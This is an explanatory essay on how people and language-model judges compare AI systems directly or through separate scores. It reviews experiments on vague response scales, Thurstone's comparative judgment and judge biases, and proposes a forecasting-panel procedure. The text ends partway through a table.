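If an evaluator gives a rival's model 65, a client can't tell from the number alone whether to adjust it. The 65 may be the average of the published results, which still needs to move toward the prior average, or a best guess that already allows for how little the company has published. Double counting is more likely when several people handle the same estimate. If the prior average is 50, an analyst might lower the model from 80 to 65 because the evidence is thin. If a manager then sees the note "low confidence" and halves the distance to the average again, the reported score will be 57.5. If the score measures danger,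 the second adjustment makes a dangerous rival look safer than the evidence warrants.

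## The view that vague response scales create much of the gap

Participants in Moore and Small's quiz experiment neglected the other person's score far more when answering on a verbal scale than when answering in points, although they had the same information both times. Moore argues that labels such as "well below average" cause much of the gap between direct and separate comparisons.

Respondents have to decide for themselves what the points on a verbal scale mean. Moore takes an example from Chambers and colleagues, who asked students how likely they were to win free hockey tickets compared with the average student, on a scale from −5 ("much less") to +5 ("much more"). A student who thinks her chances are 20% better than average cannot tell whether to answer +4 or +5. She may think about how unlikely she is to win at all, and so pick a lower number. She would then be answering a comparative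 question partly with an absolute evaluation, which Moore calls conflation.

Conflation can look just like neglect of the referent. Measure each score from the middle of its scale again, and let *c* be the share of the target's own quality that leaks into the answer:

direct comparison = (score(target) − score(referent)) + *c* × score(target)

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and two AI systems are equally good, both scoring +2. The evaluator's answer is 0 + 1 = +1, in favour of whichever system is the target. If both score −2, the answer is −1. Differential weighting predicts the same pattern, and regression can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. The formula simplifies to 1.5 × score(target) − score(referent), so the referent appears to get only two thirds of the target's weight, even though the evaluator subtracted its score in full.

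Moore changed only the response scale. If people are conflating relative judgments with absolute ones, clearer labels should shrink the bias, whereas theories of differential weighting give no reason to expect a change.

### Four measures of the same belief

The experiment with 139 students, the first of Moore's four, measured each student's belief in four ways. The students took an easy or a hard trivia quiz and then received truthful feedback. Some learned their own score, some also saw the scores of ten earlier participants, and the rest learned only what percentage of others they had beaten. They could then bet up to $3 on beating one of the ten, picked at random. They also estimated their own score and that opponent's, rated themselves against everyone else on a verbal scale, and stated what percentage of the group had scored below them.

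| Measure | Easy quiz | Hard quiz | Variance explained by difficulty | Correlation with actual score | Correlation with actual percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal scale, 1 to 7 | 4.96 | 3.30 | 29% | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Percentile rank | 58.8 | 39.7 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Own estimated score minus opponent's | +0.59 | −0.77 | 17% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Bet | $1.64 | $1.01 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

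The verbal scale and the percentile question both ask for a direct comparison, yet difficulty had about twice as much effect on the verbal answers (an eta squared of 0.29 against 0.14), so asking directly can't fully explain why those answers were so extreme. The evidence for a difference between these two measures was strong (p = 0.002), and stronger than the evidence for the format gap itself, which is the difference between the verbal scale and the separate estimates (p = 0.06).

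The verbal question asked students how they compared with others, but the correlations suggest that their answers also reflected their absolute performance. Their answers correlated more strongly with the number of questions they got right than with their actual rank.

Moore also calculated how much weight each measure gave the opponent's estimated score. That score had 63% as much weight as the student's own score on the verbal scale, 72% for percentiles and 79% for bets. Simply subtracting one score from the other gave 82%, so the apparent neglect of the opponent nearly disappeared in the bets.

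Clearer measures did not remove the effect of difficulty, though. Students who took the easy quiz placed themselves 19 percentile points higher than those who took the hard one. The type of feedback made no reliable difference to the effect, and Moore concluded that his feedback was too weak. Because the students were judging themselves, pride or disappointment could also have affected their answers.

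### Comparing strangers with known scores

In the other three experiments, participants compared strangers whose scores they knew. Moore showed 64 people an easy or a hard quiz, along with the scores of ten people who had taken it. Those scores averaged 8.6 out of 10 on the easy quiz and 1.5 on the hard one. Participants rated each person from 1 to 7 against the whole group and estimated the percentage of the group that had scored lower.

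The ten ratings should have averaged about 4, since the amounts by which people are above and below their own average cancel out. Instead they averaged 4.50 for the easy quiz and 3.74 for the hard one. The average percentiles were 42.5 and 39.1, a difference that could have been due to chance. (Even perfect answers would average below 50 here. If ten people all have different scores, the average share of the group below each of them is 45%.)

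The distribution of scores could also explain the verbal ratings. On the easy quiz, most people scored slightly above average and a few scored far below it. Someone who rated everybody above average a 5 and everybody below average a 3 would therefore give an average rating above 4 without any conflation.

The third experiment avoided this problem by using only two scores. Sixty-six participants saw either an 8 and a 9 or a 1 and a 2, and compared each person with the other on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". Their two ratings should have averaged 4, because one person was better by exactly as much as the other was worse. The average was 4.14 for the good scores and 3.91 for the poor ones. This experiment used no numerical scale, so it showed the bias but not the effect of the labels.

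Moore's fourth experiment tested the effect of the scale labels. He showed 114 students the same pairs of scores and asked them, "How did Person A do on the trivia quiz, compared to Person B?" Each student answered twice for each person, once on a seven-point scale labeled "much worse", "same" and "much better", and once on a seven-point scale labeled "3 points worse", "same score" and "3 points better". Moore varied which labels came first, which person came first, and whether students compared the two people or rated them individually first.

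| Labels | Average comparison, scores of 8 and 9 | Average comparison, scores of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 4.27 | 3.96 |
| Numerical | 4.03 | 3.97 |

With verbal labels, the students rated each of two good performances as better than the other by about a quarter of a scale point on average, though the two cannot both be better. With numerical labels, the averages for good and poor scores did not differ significantly.

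The correlations show the same pattern. Perfect comparisons would have correlated with the absolute scores at 0.14, simply because 9 is more than 8 and 2 is more than 1. The students' numerical answers correlated with those scores at 0.15, and their verbal answers at 0.24.

The poor scores provide less support for Moore's view. Their verbal average of 3.96 is too close to 4 to show any bias and is almost the same as the numerical average of 3.97. Nearly all the conflation in this experiment came from the good scores. The third experiment found a small bias against poor scores, so the effect for poor scores remains uncertain.

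### When absolute quality enters the answer

The fourth experiment rules out several rival explanations. Missing information can't explain the bias, because students knew both scores exactly and had no reason to discount either one or move it toward an average. The bias also can't come from egocentrism or from comparing an individual with a group, because students weren't judging themselves and didn't have to make that kind of comparison.

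Focalism is harder to exclude. Each question still named a target, and a student who thought mostly about that target would also rate each of two good performances as better than the other. Moore considers this unlikely because students had little reason to focus on either person, but naming one of them in the question may have been enough to make students do so. A defender of focalism would have to explain why the bias almost vanished when only the labels changed, perhaps by arguing that the word "points" prompted students to look at both scores.

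Moore concludes that conflation happens at the response stage, when people translate what they think into a mark on a scale. If absolute quality had already distorted their impression of who did better, their numerical answers would have been biased too.

A student who knows that the scores are 9 and 8 can answer "1 point better" by subtraction alone. The accurate numerical answers therefore show that people can compare two known scores, but not that their general impression of the two performances was unbiased. An evaluator who has read long reports on two AI systems usually has no such scores to subtract.

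### What clear labels leave unexplained

Moore accepts that conflation is not the only cause, and the effect of difficulty shrank as he removed the other causes. Difficulty explained 29% of the variance in the verbal comparisons in the first experiment, where students judged themselves, but only 10% in each of the last two. The experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly how much of the original effect came from the labels, but much of it probably came from something else.

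The trivia players in Windschitl, Kruger and Simms's experiments gave biased answers even in percentages, which have a clear meaning. Conflation does not explain why their answers changed when the question was about the opponent. Regression toward the average also affects estimates in points or percentages. In Moore's first experiment, the separate estimates still favoured students who had taken the easy quiz.

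The experiments with pictures of sofas and hotel rooms are a more serious problem for Moore's view. If absolute quality influences verbal comparisons, people should always rate an attractive target above equally attractive alternatives, but Windschitl and colleagues found that this depended on when they marked the target. The response labels were equally vague in every case, so attention must have mattered as well.

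Vague labels therefore explain the gap between formats better than they explain the underlying bias. Most experiments that compare the two formats also change the response scale, pairing a direct question on a verbal scale with separate estimates that are often in points or percentages.

### Comparisons hidden in separate ratings

If vague labels distort direct comparisons, they should also distort separate ratings that use them. Moore agrees that they do, but argues that the distortion affects the target and the referent alike, so it cancels out when we subtract one rating from the other.

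His fourth experiment shows a distortion that does not cancel. Students also rated each performance on its own, from 0 to 10. When the labels were "zero correct", "five correct" and "ten correct", their ratings averaged 8.46 for the good scores and 1.51 for the poor ones, almost exactly right. With labels from "very badly" to "very well", the averages were 7.94 and 2.71, so the difference shrank by a quarter, from 6.95 points to 5.23. The distortion was smaller when students had answered the numerical questions first.

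Moore interprets this as the reverse effect, in which relative standing affects an absolute rating. Two correct answers may seem less bad when everyone does badly on the quiz. People may also be avoiding the ends of a verbal scale, and his data do not clearly separate the two explanations.

In *Judgments of Performance*, Burson and Klayman (2005) proposed that people understand vague scales as implicitly relative. They found that people weighted themselves and others much more evenly when predicting a concrete measure of performance than when judging general skill. The weights were also more even when people had tried the task. A student who rates her chess at 7 out of 10 may already mean that she plays better than most of her classmates. If so, her separate rating of the classmates does little to predict her direct comparison, and she will appear in a regression to have ignored them.

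A recent study found evidence of such hidden comparisons in ordinary survey questions. In *Never … Often?*, Strueder, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked 455 undergraduates how often they did eight things related to health, such as flossing and eating red meat. The students first answered on a seven-point scale that had verbal labels at its ends and mentioned nobody else. They also gave a number, such as times per month, and compared themselves directly with the average person, their close peers, expert advice, themselves a year earlier and the average European.

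The students' own numbers explained 55% of the variance in their verbal ratings. Adding the five comparisons raised this to 68%. In a second study, with 234 students, the comparisons added 8.3 percentage points.

Using similar scales for both kinds of question could explain some of this. As a check, the researchers included a comparison with the average European, which they expected to have little bearing on how students rated themselves. After they controlled for it, the comparison with the average person still added 4.5 points in the first study and 3.5 in the second.

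The second study also asked for numerical estimates of how often other people did each thing. These estimates added only 3.3 percentage points to the variance in direct comparisons that the students' own numbers explained, so Strueder and colleagues suspect that people rely on a general impression, such as "more than most", instead of comparing two frequencies. Subtracting one numerical estimate from the other explained only about 30% of the variance in the direct comparisons.

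These correlations don't prove that the comparisons caused the ratings. People may misremember their own habits, so "more than most" could contain some true information that their monthly count missed. Strueder and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Wänke that gives better evidence of cause. Students reported how often they went to the cinema, and their verbal answers, but not their numerical ones, depended on whether they believed the study was about city residents or fellow students. Strueder and colleagues leave open whether comparisons usually change how frequent a behaviour seems or only what people mean by "often".

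Subtraction can therefore go wrong when an evaluator rates two AI systems against different standards. In an invented example, a programming assistant makes a serious error in 5% of its answers, while similar assistants average 10%. A medical assistant makes one in 3% of its answers, while similar assistants average 1%. An evaluator who compares each assistant with similar ones might reasonably say that the programming assistant "rarely" makes serious errors and the medical one "often" does. For a client who wanted to compare the two assistants with each other, subtracting those ratings would make the programming assistant look more reliable, although its error rate is higher.

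### Two vague questions rewritten

A question can be vague about what it measures as well as about its response scale. Moore avoided the first kind of vagueness in his experiments because everyone knew he was counting correct answers. There is no agreed way to measure how "capable" or "dangerous" an AI system is.

Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, found that people's wish to think well of themselves inflated their claims to be better than average. Clearer standards of assessment or definitions of the trait reduced or removed that inflation. In a blog post, *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, Moore gives the example of drivers, who can all rate themselves the best and all be right if each has their own idea of good driving. Similarly, one AI company could call its model the safest because it refuses more dangerous requests, and another because its model makes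 fewer mistakes. A precise question prevents this by stating a unit, a population and a date.

Take "How capable is A compared with B?", with answers from "much less" to "much more". A client interested in programming could ask instead:

> On 1 March 2027, an independent tester will give A and B the same 200 bugs, chosen at random from those users reported in public software projects in January 2027. How many will A fix on its first attempt? How many will B fix on its first attempt?

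The unit is faults fixed, the population is the faults reported that January, and the date determines which versions of A and B the tester will use. The client can also ask directly how many more or fewer faults A will fix than B. The test can then prove the answer wrong, but the answer covers only programming. A client who also cares about biology or translation needs to ask more questions.

"How dangerous is A compared with B?" is vaguer still, because it could refer to how often a system causes harm, how serious the harm is, or how much it causes in total. For one kind of harm, the client could ask:

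> Out of every million conversations that adults in the United Kingdom have with A between 1 January and 30 June 2027, how many will include medical advice that a panel of three doctors would judge likely to cause serious injury? How many out of every million conversations with B?

This question is about a rate, so A doesn't look worse just because more people use it. If A has ten times as many conversations as B at the same rate, it will give ten times as much harmful advice, so a client who cares about the total also needs the number of conversations.

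Having both rates also prevents confusion between ratios and differences. Moore quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's point that a high relative risk means very little if the risk is minuscule. If the rates are two conversations per million for A and one for B, A is twice as dangerous by this measure, but the difference is one conversation in a million. An evaluator who ticks "much more dangerous" could mean the ratio or the difference.

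Better wording does not give the evaluator better information. In the earlier accident example, the developer's estimates had a clear unit, but the comparison still favoured the developer's own model because the developer knew less about the rival's.

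## Which format is more accurate, including in evaluations of AI output

The size of the gap between the two formats doesn't show which is more accurate, because answers that are biased on average can still rank systems correctly. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the answers with the truth, such as the actual scores in Moore's quiz experiment. His students' verbal comparisons were more extreme than the differences between their separate estimates, but the students identified who had done well about as accurately in either format.

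That is one result about people judging themselves. The general argument for comparison comes from much older studies, in which people judged weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting.

### Distances from repeated choices

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to say how good either is. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) showed how to build a scale from these comparisons alone.

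His method relies on people being inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting many times won't always pick the same one, because each sample looks slightly better on some occasions than on others. These fluctuations rarely change the choice when one sample is much better, but they often do when the two are close. The share of choices that go to A therefore shows how far A is ahead of B:

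S(A) − S(B) = *x* × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2*r*σ(A)σ(B))

S(A) and S(B) are the positions of the two items on the scale. Each σ is the standard deviation of the judge's impressions of that item, and *r* is the correlation between the fluctuations in the two impressions. The share of choices determines *x*, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. In the simplest version of the formula, impressions of both items fluctuate equally and independently, and σ serves as the unit of measurement:

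S(A) − S(B) = 1.414 × *x*

If evaluators choose system A over system B half the time, A's lead over B, *x*, is 0. If they choose A 76% of the time, the lead is 1 unit, and at 92% it is 2 units. Nobody has to decide what "much better" means, so the vague labels that Moore studied can't distort the answers.

Judging two things together can help because of the correlation *r*. Thurstone points out that a judge in a generous mood will see both samples of handwriting as better than usual, so part of the error cancels. Suppose A is truly 1 unit better than B. The judge picks A 76% of the time if the fluctuations are independent, and 84% of the time if they correlate at 0.5. Two people who each score one sample on different days lose this benefit, though one person who scores both in the same sitting may keep it.

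Contrast has the opposite effect. An unusually fine sample can make the one beside it look worse, which makes *r* negative and exaggerates the difference between them. Thurstone guessed that contrast was strong for simple things, such as weights and greys, and slight for complex ones, such as handwriting and children's drawings, but he said this still needed testing. AI outputs are also complex, so his guess would imply that contrast between them is slight.

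Thurstone's scale also has no natural zero. The researcher sets one item at zero and measures the others relative to it, so the scale can show that A is safer than B but not that either is safe.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

A judge who sees only one item may not know how to evaluate it. Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 with two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

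AI test results could cause the same difficulty. An evaluator who learns that a model refused 93% of dangerous requests may not know whether that is good, and may base their rating on how professional the developer's report looks. The figure is easier to judge next to a rival's 99%. Telling the evaluator the average for similar models might work just as well as showing a rival's result. This reasoning extrapolates from dictionaries to AI.

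The people who saw both dictionaries still named a price for each one. Hsee's result is therefore a reason to show evaluators both systems, but not a reason to ask for a direct comparison instead of two separate scores. Many of the AI experiments below have the same limitation.

In *Is It All Relative?*, Goffin and Olson (2011) reviewed research that had used both comparative and absolute scales to rate job performance, attitudes and personality. They found evidence that the comparative ratings better captured what they were supposed to measure. They suggest that evolution may have made people better at comparing others than at judging them in isolation.

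This is consistent with the evidence that direct comparisons are biased. Researchers usually measure validity as a correlation, which stays the same if every rating is one point too high. Comparative ratings can therefore have good discrimination accuracy and poor mean-level accuracy. Goffin and Olson also define an absolute rating as one made on a scale that doesn't mention anyone else. That is a single rating, whereas separate elicitation uses the difference between two, so their review doesn't show whether a direct comparison is better than that difference.

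### Trivial differences and inflated reliability

Comparison can also draw attention to differences that don't matter. Thurstone's formula measures how reliably people can tell two systems apart, not how much the difference matters to them. If 99% of evaluators notice that A answers slightly faster than B, the formula puts the two systems 3.3 units apart on speed, more than three times the gap that a 76% majority implies, even though someone who used only one of them might never think about its speed.

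Schools and universities have run into another problem. Some of them now grade essays and artwork by comparative judgment, in which assessors repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work. A statistical model then gives each piece a score θ, using a formula much like Thurstone's:

chance that assessors prefer *i* to *j* = exp(θ(*i*) − θ(*j*)) / (1 + exp(θ(*i*) − θ(*j*)))

In 2012 Alastair Pollitt claimed that this method was more reliable than marking with a list of criteria. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, explain why the claim was probably too optimistic. Pollitt's study was adaptive, meaning that a computer chose which pieces to compare next, and it measured reliability with this formula:

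reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

The reliability estimate can be too high when a computer selects the pairs in certain ways or when assessors disagree about what makes work good. If the estimated scores have a variance of 2.0 and an average squared standard error of 0.2, the formula gives a reliability of 0.90. But if the true scores have a variance of only 1.0, about half of the estimated variance is error, and the real reliability is closer to 0.50.

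Based on simulations, Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41 comparisons per item to estimate the true spread accurately, although they say this number partly depends on the conditions they simulated. Ranking ten AI systems to that standard would take 205 comparisons, since each comparison involves two systems.

Even a reliable ranking may be wrong. If all the evaluators prefer longer answers, their choices will produce a very consistent ranking of the answers by length.

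### AI judges that see one answer or two

Developers often use one language model, called the judge, to grade the output of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. In pointwise evaluation, the judge gets one output at a time and scores it. In pairwise evaluation, it gets two outputs together. Some researchers then ask it to pick the better one, which is a direct comparison. Others ask it to score each one, which is separate elicitation with both outputs in view, though they also call this pairwise.

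For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 pairs of AI answers in 47 varieties of language. At least three people graded both answers in each pair from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, use of local expressions or knowledge of local facts, depending on the question. Eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, then graded 1,766 of the pairs. The researchers treated the human grades as the truth and used each model's two grades for a pair to check whether it had identified the right winner or correctly found a tie.

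The table averages the eight judges' individual results. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a judge's grades matched the human grades across the five points of the scale.

| What the judge saw | F1 score for grades | Correct winner or tie |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5 | 41.5% |
| One answer and three graded examples | 30.6 | 41.7% |
| Both answers | 35.9 | 56.8% |

Every judge did better when it saw both answers, by up to 18 percentage points in picking the winner or identifying a tie. Graded examples improved the match with human grades but hardly helped the judges rank two answers. An example can show a judge roughly what a 3 looks like, but it may not help the judge decide which of two good answers to the same question deserves the higher grade.

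Detailed grading criteria partly substituted for a second answer. They raised the share of correct outcomes by 2.5 percentage points when judges saw one answer and by about 1 point when judges saw two.

The human graders also saw both answers at once. If contrast affected their grades, the judges that saw both answers may have matched those grades partly by making the same error. Even the best judge got only 59% of the outcomes right.

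### Better rankings without better error detection

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges as well as AI ones. Professional linguists marked the errors, and how serious they were, in two Russian translations of each of 300 English passages. They saw both translations of a passage together, and their marks served as the standard. The other human judges were Russian speakers with strong English but no training in translation, who marked errors while seeing either both translations or only one.

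The researchers also had language models judge translations under the same two arrangements. In both, the judge wrote a separate report on each translation, and the researchers inferred from the reports which one the judge considered better. The table shows how results changed when judges saw both translations instead of one, with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, as the AI example.

| Judge | Experts' errors that the judge found | Judge's errors that experts also marked | Correct rankings |
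|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 31.8% → 39.3% | 46.4% → 47.1% | 65.0% → 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.9% → 32.5% | 49.1% → 53.7% | 68.0% → 73.3% |

People found more errors when they saw both translations. They also ranked the translations slightly better, by three percentage points, or only about nine of the 300 pairs. Gemini also ranked the translations better when it saw both, but it found fewer errors. Seeing both improved GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's rankings for accuracy and fluency, but neither model became better at detecting errors overall.

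This is possible because a ranking depends only on differences, so a judge that misses the same mistake in both translations can still rank them correctly. Popov and colleagues did not test whether shared mistakes caused the result, but the possibility matters for judgments of danger. If two AI systems share a serious flaw, an evaluator who looks for differences could rank them correctly and never report the flaw.

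### Naming the winner or subtracting the scores

The experiments by Whitehouse and Popov and their colleagues show the value of seeing both outputs, but they don't compare a direct answer with the difference between two scores. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with recordings of speech. Its main judge was GPT-4o-Audio, an OpenAI model that can process sound.

In the direct format, the model heard two recordings and named the one with better sound quality. In the separate format, it scored each recording alone from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the one with the higher score as its choice. A choice was correct if human listeners had given that recording the higher average rating. The researchers counted equal scores as half right, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate in either format.

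| Format | English | Mandarin | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, no examples | 52.8% | 46.5% | 51.5% |
| Separate scores, four examples joined into one recording | 55.3% | 59.3% | 53.5% |
| Direct comparison, no examples | 70.5% | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Direct comparison by two people | 71.0% | 78.0% | 77.5% |

Direct comparison was clearly better, and the standard didn't obviously favor it, because the listeners had rated recordings on an absolute scale. But the model was very bad at scoring, typically missing the listeners' average by 1.3 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. Subtracting one nearly uninformative score from another can't produce a good comparison, so the result may not apply to a judge that scores well.

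Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, found no consistent advantage for either format. Twelve language models that anyone can download judged human-written counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful messages) on four qualities, such as coherence and aggressiveness. Each model both scored the replies one at a time and compared them in pairs. Five experts had already scored the replies, and the researchers used those scores to decide which reply in each pair was better.

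They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The formats did not differ significantly in agreement, either for two replies to the same message (p = 0.073) or for replies to different messages (p = 0.188).

That overall result combines models that could use the scale with models that couldn't. Four of the twelve gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 tests, so every pair in those tests counted as a tie and kappa was zero. Some models that varied their scores did better in the separate format. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged the coherence of two replies to the same message, its kappa was 0.35 for separate scores and 0.25 for direct comparisons, a statistically significant difference. For Mixtral 8×7B, in a version of the test that included examples, the figures were 0.34 and 0.07.

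The standard may have favoured separate scores here. The experts never compared replies directly, and they gave equal coherence scores to both replies in 224 of the 450 pairs that answered the same message. A model that ranked a slightly better reply higher in one of those pairs would count as wrong. Manakul and colleagues used averages across listeners, which rarely produce exact ties.

Both formats did much worse when the two replies answered different messages. Qwen's kappa for coherence fell to 0.08 for separate scores and 0.06 for direct comparisons. If this holds more widely, evaluators should compare AI systems on the same tasks, whichever format they use.

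The models also agreed with each other far more than with the experts. When they judged the coherence of replies to the same message, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. AI judges can therefore agree closely with each other and still disagree with experts.

### Choosing between nearly equal answers

Direct comparison produces a winner even when two answers are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers that were deliberately close in quality. Each model compared every pair 50 times and also scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. In the direct comparisons, the answers appeared in random order, and the judge could declare a tie.

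On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. For each judge, this flip rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. Yet GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison can suggest a real difference between answers when the judge's own scores show almost none.

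Direct comparison may instead have picked up real differences that the scores compressed. Most verdicts were quite stable, with a median flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The answers also scored about 9.3 and 9.4 on average, close to the top of the scale, which left little room for the scores to separate them. Yagubyan had no human verdicts on these pairs, so there is no way to tell from the data which explanation is right.

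The separate scores were noisy too, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 points when a judge scored the same answer repeatedly. If the errors follow a bell curve and one answer deserves 0.36 points more than another, scoring each answer once would put the worse one ahead about a third of the time. With a gap of 0.19 points, this would happen about 41% of the time. Rounding to whole numbers would turn some of these reversals into ties. By this rough calculation, one direct comparison was more repeatable than one pair of scores.

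Repeatable verdicts can still depend on irrelevant features, such as a recording's volume. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges of speech, five of which could make direct comparisons. When the researchers made a recording 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, those five judges favoured the louder version 57.8% of the time on average, counting ties as half. The bias was less consistent in separate scores. One judge gave both versions identical scores but preferred the louder one in direct comparisons.

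In direct comparisons, the judges also preferred speech that expressed the same meaning in richer language, choosing it 71% of the time, but their separate scores showed no consistent preference for it. Adding silence to the shorter recording or repeating its words did not make the judges prefer it, so they were not choosing the richer version just because it was longer. Human listeners chose the richer version only 55% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. However, they shared the judges' bias towards loudness, choosing the louder recording 61% of the time.

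Separate scores did not remove every bias, as the speaker's emotional tone still affected four of the five judges that gave them. The scores may have looked fairer on loudness only because they were less sensitive to differences of any kind. A scale that cannot register a small irrelevant difference may also miss a small relevant one, which would help explain why GPT-4o-Audio's own scores ranked recordings so poorly.

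### Noise, order and the target

A direct comparison can go wrong in three ways that call for different tests:

- Noise makes a judge answer differently when the question and the evidence stay the same.
- An order effect makes the answer depend on which output the judge sees first.
- Bias towards the target makes the answer depend on which output the question is about, as in "How good is A compared with B?"

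Suppose A and B are equally good, and a client asks a judge about them using four versions of a question, many times each. This invented table shows how often the judge favours A.

| | A is the target | B is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees A first | 70% | 60% |
| Judge sees A second | 40% | 30% |

The four figures average 50%, so A has no real lead. Showing A first adds 30 percentage points, and making A the target adds 10. The remaining inconsistency within each version is noise. A client who asked only the top left version a thousand times could wrongly become very confident that A was better.

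Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 was needed to match it 95% of the time. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, can also reduce noise. At a temperature of zero, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

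Neither remedy ensures that the judge's verdicts are correct. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 tests. The two models also disagreed on seven of the 29 pairs, even after 50 comparisons each.

The evidence on whether presentation order affects judgments is mixed. Manakul and colleagues swapped the positions of two recordings and found that GPT-4o-Audio changed its choice in up to 32% of cases when judging how the speech sounded, compared with less than 15% when judging what the speaker said. For sound quality, changes were more common when the recordings were close in quality. Some changes may have been noise, since a judge can also change its answer when the order stays the same. Popov and colleagues found no significant effect of order when models wrote a full report on each translation, perhaps because that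 task makes a judge examine both.

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 pairs. But the order varied at random, so a judge that preferred whichever came first would have chosen each answer about half the time. GPT-4o-mini's median flip rate of 4% suggests that it responded mostly to the answers rather than their order. GPT-4o-mini had also written one answer in every pair, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own writing could explain part of the result.

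None of these AI experiments tested for bias towards the target. The direct questions had judges choose the better output, so both outputs had the same role. The results therefore can't show whether AI judges neglect the referent the way the trivia players neglected their opponents. A neutral question such as "Which output is better?" may avoid the problem, but a survey question such as "How dangerous is A compared with B?" does not.

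### From single outputs to whole systems

These experiments also provide no direct evidence about AI experts who compare whole systems. Most of the judges were language models, and the human judges were graders, listeners and linguists. All of them judged individual answers, recordings or translations. To learn which format is more accurate for experts, researchers would have to ask them about the capability or danger of the same systems in both formats, then check the answers against later test results or incidents.

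Judgments of single outputs can sometimes be combined into a good ranking of systems. Manakul and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the spoken responses of 13 systems with those of GPT-4o-Audio on 82 instructions. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.91 with one based on human preferences. They did not also rank the systems from separate scores, so the result doesn't show which format would have been more accurate.

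A judge can read two answers in full, but an expert comparing two systems can't examine everything they might do. The expert has to generalise from a few tests, and may have far more information about one system than the other. Rational discounting and regression toward the average both depend on that imbalance. The output experiments mostly remove it by giving the judge the same kind of evidence about each side, so they can't show how either format performs when the judge knows much more about one side.

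Counting wins also ignores how serious a failure is. Suppose A gives a slightly better answer than B to 99 questions out of 100, but its answer to the last one would help someone make a poison. A still wins 99% of the comparisons. Separate scores for harm could reveal the problem if the scale has room for a failure that serious and the client looks at the worst score as well as the average. If the dangerous answer appears only once in a million conversations, a test of 100 questions will almost certainly miss it in either format.

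An expert may also know things about a system that its output doesn't reveal, such as who can use it, what tools it can operate and how quickly its developer can shut it down. Two systems that write equally good code pose different risks if one can only suggest it and the other can run it on a company's servers.

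## How forecasters can elicit and check a comparison

The experiments so far don't show which format is more accurate when experts compare whole AI systems, so a forecasting panel has good reason to use both. If the two formats give different answers, the panel knows that something needs checking. It can also check for bias towards the target by asking half its members to compare system A with system B and the other half to compare B with A.

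### A procedure for a panel

An organiser could run the panel in five steps:

1. Fix the measure, the conditions and the date. For the earlier test of 200 software bugs, this includes deciding which tools each system may use, how long it may run and how to break a tie.
2. Ask every forecaster for a probability distribution for A's score and another for B's.
3. Divide the panel at random. Ask one half for the chance that A will beat B, and the other half for the chance that B will beat A.
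4. Check whether the two halves' average answers total 100%, and whether they match the chance that the separate forecasts imply.
5. Return any discrepancy to the panel, along with the forecasters' reasons, and ask for new answers.

Asking everyone both versions of the question would not work as well. Someone who has just given A a 62% chance will usually subtract that from 100% and give B 38%, so the second answer is not an independent check on the first.

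The order of the second and third steps matters too. Forecasting both scores first probably makes people think about both systems, which may improve their comparison but hide how they would usually make it. Asking for the comparison first is therefore better for an organiser who mainly wants to detect bias.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two formats for eliciting the distributions. Forecasters can give a probability for each range of scores, such as 101 to 120 bugs, or they can give quantiles, such as the score that A has a 5% chance of falling below. A forecaster who puts the 5% and 95% points for A at 99 and 145 is 90% sure that A will fix between 99 and 145 bugs. If the distribution is a bell curve, its standard deviation is the width of that range divided by 3.29, which is 14.

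### A panel whose answers total 117%

Suppose 40 forecasters take part. On average, they expect A to fix 122 bugs and B to fix 120, with a standard deviation of 14 for each, so A's expected lead is 2 bugs. If their errors about the two systems are independent, that lead has a standard deviation of 19.8, and A has a 54% chance of fixing more bugs. The forecasters give different answers when asked for this chance directly.

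| Basis | Chance that A wins | Chance that B wins |
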